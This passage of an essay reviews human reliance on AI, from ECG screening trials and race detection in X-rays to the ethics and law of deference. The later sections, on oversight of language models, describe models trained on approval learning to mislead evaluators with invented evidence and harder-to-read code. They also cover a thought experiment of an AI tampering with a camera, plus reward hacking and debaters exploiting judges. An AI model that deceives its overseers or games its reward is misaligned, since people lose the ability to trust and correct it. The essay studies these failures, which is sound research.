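*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports on EAGLE, a randomised trial of the Mayo software in 45 clinics and hospitals. The researchers assigned 120 primary care teams, with 358 clinicians, either to receive the software's results or to work as usual. They randomised whole teams so that clinicians used to the alerts would not also treat patients in the comparison group. The software analysed ECGs from 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure and flagged about 6% of them. When it flagged a patient in the AI group, the clinician received an email suggesting that they consider an ultrasound, then reminders if they neither ordered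 one nor gave a reason.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of different software on 13,631 patients at a hospital in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. Both trials counted a heart as weak if it had an ejection fraction of 50% or lower within a set time of the ECG, which was 90 days in EAGLE and 30 days in Taiwan.

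| | EAGLE, with AI | EAGLE, without | Taiwan, with AI | Taiwan, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients: new diagnosis of a weak heart | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Flagged patients: had an ultrasound | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Flagged patients: new diagnosis | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |

The software also flagged patients in the control groups, but their doctors never saw the flags. In EAGLE, the alerts led to about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients, with little change in the total number of ultrasounds.

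Half of the flagged patients in EAGLE's AI group had no ultrasound, although the software had been tested on tens of thousands of patients and the scan is safe. Among the flagged patients who were scanned, roughly 39% had a weak heart (19.5 divided by 49.6). About 350 flagged patients were not scanned. If weak hearts were only half as common among them, clinicians would have left about 70 undiagnosed. Per 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses, so the extra scans found weak hearts at least as often as the scans clinicians would have ordered anyway.

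In Taiwan, the alerts didn't increase the number of flagged patients who had an ultrasound, but a larger share of the scans found a weak heart (34% with alerts and 20% without). More flagged patients saw a cardiologist when doctors received alerts (29.3% compared with 23.5%). The cardiologists couldn't see the pattern in the ECG either, but they may have been better at judging from symptoms and history which patients needed a scan. This explanation is tentative because Tsai and colleagues examined these consultations only after noticing how doctors had used ultrasound.

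*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined the two trials with a third, from Nigeria, and estimated one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial provides little evidence about whether doctors follow AI, because every woman in its AI group had an ultrasound at the start regardless of what the software reported.

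More diagnoses don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the AI group and 4.5% in the other group died within 30 days. That is no real difference, though 30 days is a short time for heart treatment to save lives. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) that neither trial was designed to show whether patients benefit.

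### Why clinicians ignored the alerts

*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) draws on conversations with 29 clinicians from ten EAGLE teams, five that had followed the alerts most often and five that had followed them least. Many of the reasons for ignoring an alert had nothing to do with whether it was correct. Some patients had more urgent problems, such as cancer or, in one case, end-stage liver disease. Sometimes another department had ordered the ECG, and the clinician wasn't sure whose job it was to respond. The alerts also came by email, outside the patient's record, and often when no appointment was due. Following one up could mean phoning a patient unexpectedly to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so".

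These clinicians had information about their patients that the software lacked, whereas the people who overruled lie-detection software had almost nothing except the statement. Some of the clinicians' decisions not to scan were therefore reasonable, so the 50% without a scan can't be treated as a rate of underreliance.

Other clinicians seem to have judged the software from very few cases. One received alerts about patients with known heart disease, thought they made no sense, and after the first couple "started almost disregarding" them. Those alerts may well have been correct, even if they told the doctor nothing new. Most flagged patients have normal ultrasounds, so a clinician who follows up two or three alerts may easily see only false alarms, even if the software is working as well as it did in tests.

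Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* describes a study of the 165 clinicians in EAGLE's AI group whose use of the alerts the researchers could analyse. Those who followed the recommendations most were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them least. They tended to have less experience with complex patients, but did not differ significantly in age or years in practice. Experience with complex patients may make a doctor more confident about deciding who needs a scan, even though it doesn't help anyone see the pattern in the ECG. The lower diagnosis rate among clinicians who followed the recommendations least suggests that some of this confidence was misplaced, although those with more complex patients may have had better reasons to hold back. Mayo Clinic holds a patent on the technology and may profit from it.

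### Race in an X-ray

An ultrasound shows whether the ECG software was right about a patient, but not what the software responded to. Gerlt, Chaudhary and Olafiranye (2026), in *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, explain how a network can learn the wrong thing, a problem called shortcut learning. If many of the training examples of an irregular heart rhythm happen to have a pulse near 88 beats per minute, the network may learn to rely on that pulse and then miss the same rhythm in a patient whose heart beats faster. Testing the software at other hospitals can expose the problem, but outsiders often can't run the test. According to Bollmann and colleagues, researchers who wanted to compare programs for detecting weak hearts could obtain only 4 of the 51 published programs.

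A patient's race is one possible shortcut. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists can't do. On the index used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals whose images were not used in training.

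The researchers then tried to find out how the networks identified race. Predicting race from body-mass index alone scored only 0.55. Predictions from patients' diagnoses scored 0.61, as did predictions from breast density on mammograms. Removing the brightest parts of X-rays, which carry information about bone density, made little difference, nor did using only part of the image, so the cue was not confined to one organ or to a label in the corner. The researchers also filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes, and the networks could still predict race from some images that no longer looked like X-rays to a radiologist. These tests rule out the simplest explanations but don't show which features the networks used.

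A network trained to find disease could use a patient's race without anyone intending it. If doctors had diagnosed a disease less often in Black patients because those patients had less access to care, the training data would make the disease look rarer among them than it is. A network that could detect race might then require stronger signs of disease before flagging a Black patient than it would for other patients.

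A radiologist using such a network would see only that it had detected no disease. She might miss the disease too, and if she spotted it, the network's mistake would look like any other. She can't see race in the image and may not know the patient's race. Even if she does, she can't tell whether it affected the result.

The overall error rate could also hide the problem. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a disease are white and 20 are Black, and that the network misses the disease in 10% of the white patients and 30% of the Black patients. It misses 14 of the 100, which may be fewer than the average radiologist would miss. Someone would notice the difference only by calculating the error rate for each group, which requires the hospital to know each patient's race and who actually has the disease. Withholding race from the network wouldn't solve the problem, since the network can infer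 race from the image.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can detect race when trained to do so. This doesn't prove that any particular diagnostic program uses race, but a hospital can't rule it out by having a radiologist look over the program's results.

### Learning to see what the machine sees

Eye doctors can't normally tell a man's retina from a woman's, but in 2018 researchers at Google reported a neural network that could, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result has no medical use, since the patient's sex is already in the record. But because the record gives the correct answer for every image, retinal photographs are useful for studying whether people can learn from a machine.

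Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network to tell sex from retinal photographs. They used visualisations of what had influenced the network to come up with 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas might differ. Nine held up on a separate set of images, and five of those held up again on a third set. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

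They taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance or than 31 people without expertise. After the training, the ophthalmologists did significantly better.

Nine of the 14 guesses failed one of the two tests, although all 14 had seemed plausible to researchers looking at the network's visualisations. A doctor who looks at such a visualisation during a consultation may think she understands the network's reasoning, but she has no second and third set of images to check her impression against.

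The training could be useful without making the ophthalmologists as accurate as the network. Someone who is right 70% of the time can tell an excellent machine from a worthless one by counting their disagreements with it over about 26 cases. Even a modest ability to see the difference would let an eye doctor notice that the software had stopped working.

This won't work for every machine. People could see the differences in the retina once someone had pointed them out. If a network can read race from an X-ray that no longer looks like one, it may be using patterns too faint or too scattered for anyone to learn. The network also may not use the five retinal differences, so the ophthalmologists may have learned a different way to reach the same answer. A different way may be better for checking the network, because it is less likely to fail in the same cases.

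### "Like the CRP level"

Doctors already rely on many tests that they couldn't explain in detail. For *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 Stockholm doctors who regularly read ECGs but had never used AI for it. One compared opaque software to an oracle and worried about its effect on conversations with patients. Another thought complete transparency might be unnecessary and gave the example of troponin, a protein doctors measure in blood to detect heart damage. Some clinicians in EAGLE also compared the software to a routine blood test.

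One of the Stockholm doctors wanted more solid evidence before accepting an AI's diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that doctors can recognise on an ECG. For other conditions, the doctor said, it might be enough to get an answer, "like the CRP level" (a blood test for inflammation). This distinction is sensible. The software should show what it found when a doctor can check it on the ECG, but highlighting a section would give doctors nothing to evaluate if none of them can see the pattern.

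Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*. Most distrusted the older software that already prints a diagnosis on ECGs, and several had learned during training to ignore it. One junior doctor described being "terrified" when the machine reported a heart attack that the doctor couldn't find on the tracing. Yet most said they wouldn't need to know how future AI reached its answers if it was accurate enough. An emergency doctor said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because there was already too much to deal with.

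The interviews recorded opinions about software that most of the doctors had never used, and people may behave differently when a real alert arrives. In EAGLE, clinicians had a well-tested program and still didn't order an ultrasound for half of the patients it flagged. The interviews suggest that explaining the software better would have made little difference. Knowing who was responsible for following up, and getting the alert while the patient was in the room, might have helped more.

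Deferring to the ECG software is only partly like deferring to a blood test. A doctor may not know how a laboratory measures troponin, but other people do, and they also know that it matters because damaged heart muscle releases it into the blood. With the ECG software, the doctor has no such experts to rely on, only evidence of how often the software is right.

### Is reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can rely on medical AI without an explanation of how it works, as long as a good test shows it is reliable. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) summarise his argument in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* before disputing it. Doctors often use treatments that no one can fully explain. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, although why it works remains obscure. London argues that good results matter more than the ability to explain them,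 so if doctors can rely on lithium because it helps patients, they can rely on software because it gives accurate answers.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They think people can be justified in believing an opaque program's results if there are good indications that it is reliable. These include formal testing, checks that small changes to the program or its data don't overturn its results, a history of successful use, and the judgment of experts in the field. But they hold that believing a result doesn't settle what to do about it. For example, a doctor can accept that a patient with terminal cancer probably has a weak heart and still decide against a scan.

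Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that accuracy is not the same as medical authority. They draw on the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who thinks doctors have authority because they know how to use a method of inquiry, not because they hold many true beliefs. A doctor can tell a patient what would count as a good reason to accept a diagnosis and how to look for more evidence. Machine learning finds correlations in a particular dataset, whereas doctors also want to know what causes what. Doctors do use treatments that nobody can explain, but the profession treats the missing explanation as a gap to fill. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that people who accept something merely because it works are acting on practical reasons, not on reasons for thinking it true. They conclude that medical AI should be one of the doctor's tools.

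Their use of randomised trials is less convincing. They cite trials as a way medicine tries to fill gaps in its knowledge of causes. But a trial of lithium shows that the drug causes patients to improve, not how it does so. EAGLE provides the same kind of evidence about the ECG software, by showing that giving clinicians the results caused more diagnoses. It is hard to see why a trial should be good enough for an unexplained drug but not for an unexplained program.

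An explanation is most useful for predicting failure, because someone who knows why a test works can often foresee which patients it won't work for. A record of past accuracy covers only patients like those in the record, and its average can hide poor results for one group. London could answer that hospitals should test each group separately, which requires no explanation, but that works only for groups somebody has thought to test. Bollmann and colleagues report that ECG programs perform worse in patients with atrial fibrillation. Researchers learned this by checking, but nobody can check every combination of age, illness and equipment in advance.

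The two sides disagree less about how doctors should use AI than about whether to call it an authority. A doctor can act on a thermometer reading without regarding the thermometer as an authority, and Kerasidou and Kerasidou accept that AI can be a useful tool. But Eryol (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, warns that a tool can become an authority in practice even if nobody thinks it should be one. Eryol advises vets to list possible diagnoses themselves before consulting AI. This would help a radiologist reading a mammogram, but it would do little for a cardiologist with a normal-looking ECG, who might not list a weak heart at all.

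### When a doctor disagrees with a better machine

If a doctor ignores an AI's flag, the patient's heart may later fail. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers what English law would expect of the doctor. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny, so doctors can't defend a bad practice just by showing that it is common.

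Berz argues that doctors currently have no general duty to follow a machine because it is more accurate on average. A program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one, and a claimant would have to show that its superiority was decisive for the patient and doctor involved. Berz thinks a duty could arise if three conditions are met: regulators have approved the program, a body such as NICE (which issues treatment guidance for the NHS) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave a particular result. A doctor who then departed from its advice would need a reason based on evidence, such as poor performance in similar patients, and not just general unease.

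Following the machine can be negligent too. Berz's examples are using a program for patients it wasn't designed for and accepting a result that contradicts other clinical evidence. When a mistake could be fatal and the doctor can't tell why the program reached its result, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. If a conventional test then confirms the result, relying on it is reasonable however opaque the program is. Berz also advises doctors to record what the program reported and how they weighed it, because courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep required records.

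These are a legal scholar's proposals, not court rulings, and the third condition fits the ECG software badly. If nobody can say in clinical terms why it flagged a patient, doctors might never have a duty to follow it, however accurate it became. Berz suggests that visualising what influenced a program could supply the missing reasons, but most of the guesses that Delavari and colleagues drew from their visualisations failed further tests.

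A court could ask whether it was reasonable to refuse an ultrasound for a patient with perhaps a one in three chance of a treatable heart condition, and might not need to decide whether the doctor should have believed the software. Berz notes that English courts have already been willing to examine a doctor's failure to use an available diagnostic test where even a small chance of serious harm made skipping it illogical.

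## People judging the work of stronger language models

The ECG software could outperform cardiologists because it learned from ultrasound results rather than cardiologists' opinions. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often have no comparable measurement to train on, and they train their models partly on whether people approve of the answers. When people can't tell whether a convincing answer is correct, this training rewards convincing answers even if they are wrong.

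### Training on approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The language model then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, which is useful for tasks such as writing a tactful letter. But if raters regularly make the same mistake, training also makes the answers they wrongly favor more likely.

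Suppose a model is right with probability c, and raters approve its correct answers with probability a and its wrong answers with probability b. The share of answers they approve is

ca + (1 − c)b.

Training can raise the share of answers that raters approve by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose a model is right half the time and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Raising the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points would raise overall approval by 3 points, while raising approval of its wrong answers by 10 points would raise overall approval by 5. If raters can't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all, greater accuracy doesn't raise approval.

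### A diamond that only looks safe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents an extreme version of this problem as a thought experiment. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. It considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal, and people would approve of that video.

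Christiano and colleagues agree that it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras. But a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera, so they think it would be dangerous to depend on always having more sensors than the AI can defeat.

One proposal is to question the AI itself. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the AI must somehow represent the tampering with the camera. Developers could therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases, in which people can see what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

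A truthful reporter, which states where the diamond is, would do as well in this training as one that states what a person would believe after watching the video, because the two always agree in simple cases. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

A blind test wouldn't separate the two reporters either if the testers got their answers from the camera. They would need ground truth from another source, such as the ultrasound in the case of a weak heart. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case. They couldn't rule out that this one would produce the wrong reporter, but they don't argue that it probably would.

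### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in real training, using two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, with the story in front of them, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

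The evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated how the students checked code.

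| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, reward based on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, they misjudged 58.5% of the story answers after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they weren't trying less hard.

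Before training, the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which exposed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One faulty program written after training passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only about 27% of the full set. The program the model wrote for the same task before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

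Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code gave the model only the beginning of each story during training. In about 87% of cases, this wasn't enough to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an answer only on how it sounded. In the formula above, this makes a and b nearly equal, so the model can increase its reward only by being more persuasive.

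The three researchers reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full stories, and the training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up, so the older model may also have contributed to that fall. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their review, says they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

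Wen's team replied in the same post that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. This defence has some merit because their evaluators were wrong 43% of the time on the story questions even before the training. But developers can usually give a reward model the text it needs, so the story experiments are better evidence of what happens when the reward can't track correctness than of how often this happens in ordinary training. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

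### "I don't know"

People who consult a chatbot for an answer may be even less likely to notice mistakes than Wen's evaluators, who were paid to find them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that a language model would probably make up an answer, and the model they used was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. The paper reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in all, and the figures in the table come from different experiments.

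| No payment for accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 30 | 76 |

The first row shows the largest drop. In the other experiments, between 17% and 36% declined without AI, and between 1% and 6% with it. The fall in correct answers means that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. It must also have led some people to give up an answer they would have got right.

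Paying participants 10 cents for a correct answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one helped only a little. In the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared automatically, people with this incentive declined to answer 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time, so they would have lost about 39 cents on average over the six questions. People without AI declined 39% of the time and were right 27% of the time, so they would have lost about 4 cents.

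Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They had probably used chatbots that were right about most things. When the researchers tried leading models, all of them failed on the hardest question, but some often answered the others correctly. A person who believes a machine is 76% accurate should follow it on a question they can't answer. The experiment shows that people didn't recognise questions the AI was likely to get wrong. The researchers say they don't know whether declining to answer would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

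In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short puzzles whose answers they could check themselves. Each puzzle had an obvious wrong answer and a correct answer that took some thought. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to answer randomly chosen puzzles correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to the rest.

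People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, compared with 45.8% for people without it. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), and those shown more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

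People could have checked these answers in a minute or so without special knowledge. Those who did better on an intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more followed more of them. In later experiments, wrong advice still affected people when they were under time pressure, and when they were paid and given feedback on each answer. So a person supervising an AI may defer to it even on a question they could have answered themselves. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", though they accept that it can be reasonable to defer to a system that is usually better.

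### Two models argue before a judge

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people could supervise AI on tasks they couldn't judge unaided. Irving and colleagues proposed one of the best-known methods, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The opposing debater will try to point out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the judge doesn't have to find it. The method works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

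Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In debates, however, making the models more persuasive helped the judges, according to a summary of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). When both sides improve, the debater with the true answer apparently gains more.

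Khan's debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On tasks without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer the question alone.

Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to make the debaters better informed, but it only imitates a gap in ability. The judge could have answered the question by reading the story, and can understand any line a debater quotes from it. A radiologist who isn't allowed to see a mammogram is in a similar position, and a colleague's description would help. A cardiologist reading an ECG that looks normal, by contrast, has the whole tracing but can't see the pattern in it. If a debater's case rests on a pattern or a chain of reasoning that the judge can't follow, there may be no quotation that would settle the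 question.

### Debates about mirror life and supersonic aircraft

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, debate itself before human judges with no expertise in the subject. They didn't hide any text. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read three short rounds of argument, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

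| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Heard from a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People gave the answers in the "after" column before any discussion. Only the rise in the first row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it probably overstates the benefit. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the others started close to it. Judges who are partly guessing can start low through bad luck, and would then tend to do better on a second attempt even without a debate. But the group in the second row started at 52% and still gained 11 points, so the debates probably helped.

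Discussing the debate with other people afterwards made no difference, but combining judges' separate answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the film experiment, by contrast, people with AI advice became more confident as they became less accurate.

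Debate also helped human judges in an earlier experiment. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics. A single adviser lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

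These judges lacked knowledge more than ability. Anyone can look up whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed and understand the answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models' scores on standard tests are a limited measure of the gap. Their experiment is more realistic than one that hides a story from the judge, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge can't follow the argument.

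### Beating the model's own score

A method of oversight can easily do better than a single adviser that is wrong half the time. Real models are usually right, so it should also do better than copying the model's answer. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges got between 84% and 93% of the same kind of questions right before any debate. A person who copied any of them would have done far better than the human judges did after a debate. But copying is only safe if the model answers honestly, and debate is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that.

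Recchia and colleagues compared human judges with the language model they were overseeing. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question the model for as long as they liked, and knew that it was usually but not always correct. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

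Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, but the overall difference (73% compared with 69%) wasn't significant. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit when the model was wrong, but their judges made more errors when the model was right.

Participants who caught the model's errors often did so by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this will stop working as models become more consistent. Wen's model contradicted itself less when it was trained on approval.

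In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 or more per question to judge an AI's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. The freelancers judged correctly about 74% of the time, and the AI's answers were correct 75% of the time. Research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

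In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that people had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works well while people know things the model doesn't, but its advantage shrinks as models improve.

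### Critiques and smaller questions

Another proposal is to have an AI criticise an answer, so that a person can check the criticism instead of the whole answer. This may be easier, just as checking a mark on a mammogram is easier than checking the whole image. If the criticism is still too hard to check, someone can criticise it in turn.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested how well people judge AI answers to exam questions, including maths from China's college entrance exam. On the maths, a small language model got 46.1% of its answers right. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%, and people who critiqued the AI's critiques reached 56.3%. People were also more confident when critiquing the critiques. On an English exam, this took them about 15 minutes, compared with 22 for critiquing the answers.

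This result is encouraging, but a model that gets more than half of a school exam wrong is not far more capable than its supervisors. People may also have done better at the later stages partly because they had more material to read. An AI critic can also mislead people if developers train it on whether people accept its criticisms, because this rewards convincing criticisms whether or not they are correct. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such aids on the kind of subtle errors that misled the evaluators in their own study.

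A person can also split a task into parts small enough to check. Recchia's second experiment tested a simple version of this. Half of the freelancers received a list of questions, written by the AI, that they could research to check its answer. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of an English sentence about crying at a funeral. The first two questions on the list were about the meaning of the verb in each translation. Someone who looked up both verbs could choose between "cry" and "scream" without learning the rest of the language.

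The lists didn't help overall: people who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. There was no such difference among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Experts had confirmed that whenever the AI's answer was wrong, at least one question on the list would probably point a non-expert towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the questions were useful, and people had to work out which ones mattered. This is only a weak test of splitting up tasks, because participants still had to judge the whole answer themselves.

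Splitting an answer into smaller parts for a person to check doesn't remove the risk of error. Suppose an answer has 20 steps, and a person judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The person will catch a single faulty step 95% of the time, but a flawless answer will pass all 20 checks only 0.95^20, or 36%, of the time, so somebody has to recheck the rejected steps. Computers can check the steps of a mathematical proof almost without error if a mathematician writes it in a suitable language. Other judgments, such as a network's prediction of a patient's race from a chest X-ray, may have no parts that a person could check.

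### Language models as judges

Developers could have AI do the judging. An AI judge is cheaper than a person and can read a long story in full. Some training already replaces human ratings with AI ones. But a weaker model can be misled too, and someone has to check whether it judges well.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it.

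Panels of AI judges did not help when all the members were copies of the same model. When three copies discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. Agreement among copies of one model, like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru, adds little evidence. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

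Developers can also use debate during training, with a weaker model as judge. Carro and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary AI feedback. In the other, debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate in a comparison of four types of oversight game, for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the AI. In all four games, the success rate fell as the overseen AI became stronger.

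AI judges also defer to other machines. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models from four companies whether short pieces of computer code contained a security flaw. They also gave the models notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present or missing. The researchers knew the right answers because they used 916 pairs of code samples, each with a flawed version and a repaired one.

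True notes barely improved accuracy. With false assurances, the share of real flaws that the models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. The models tended to look for the supposedly missing check, find it in the code and dispute the warning.

Taib's radiologists also coped better with false alarms than with missing marks, but the language models had a much easier task. Each false assurance named a particular check, and a model could have found that the check was missing by reading the code it was given. A lack of information therefore can't explain all of the models' mistakes.

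Instructions to treat the notes with suspicion didn't reliably help, and the most promising one worked in the first set of samples but not in a second. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then show it which notes had failed. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances, without reducing it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

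## A proof too long to read and a finding kept secret

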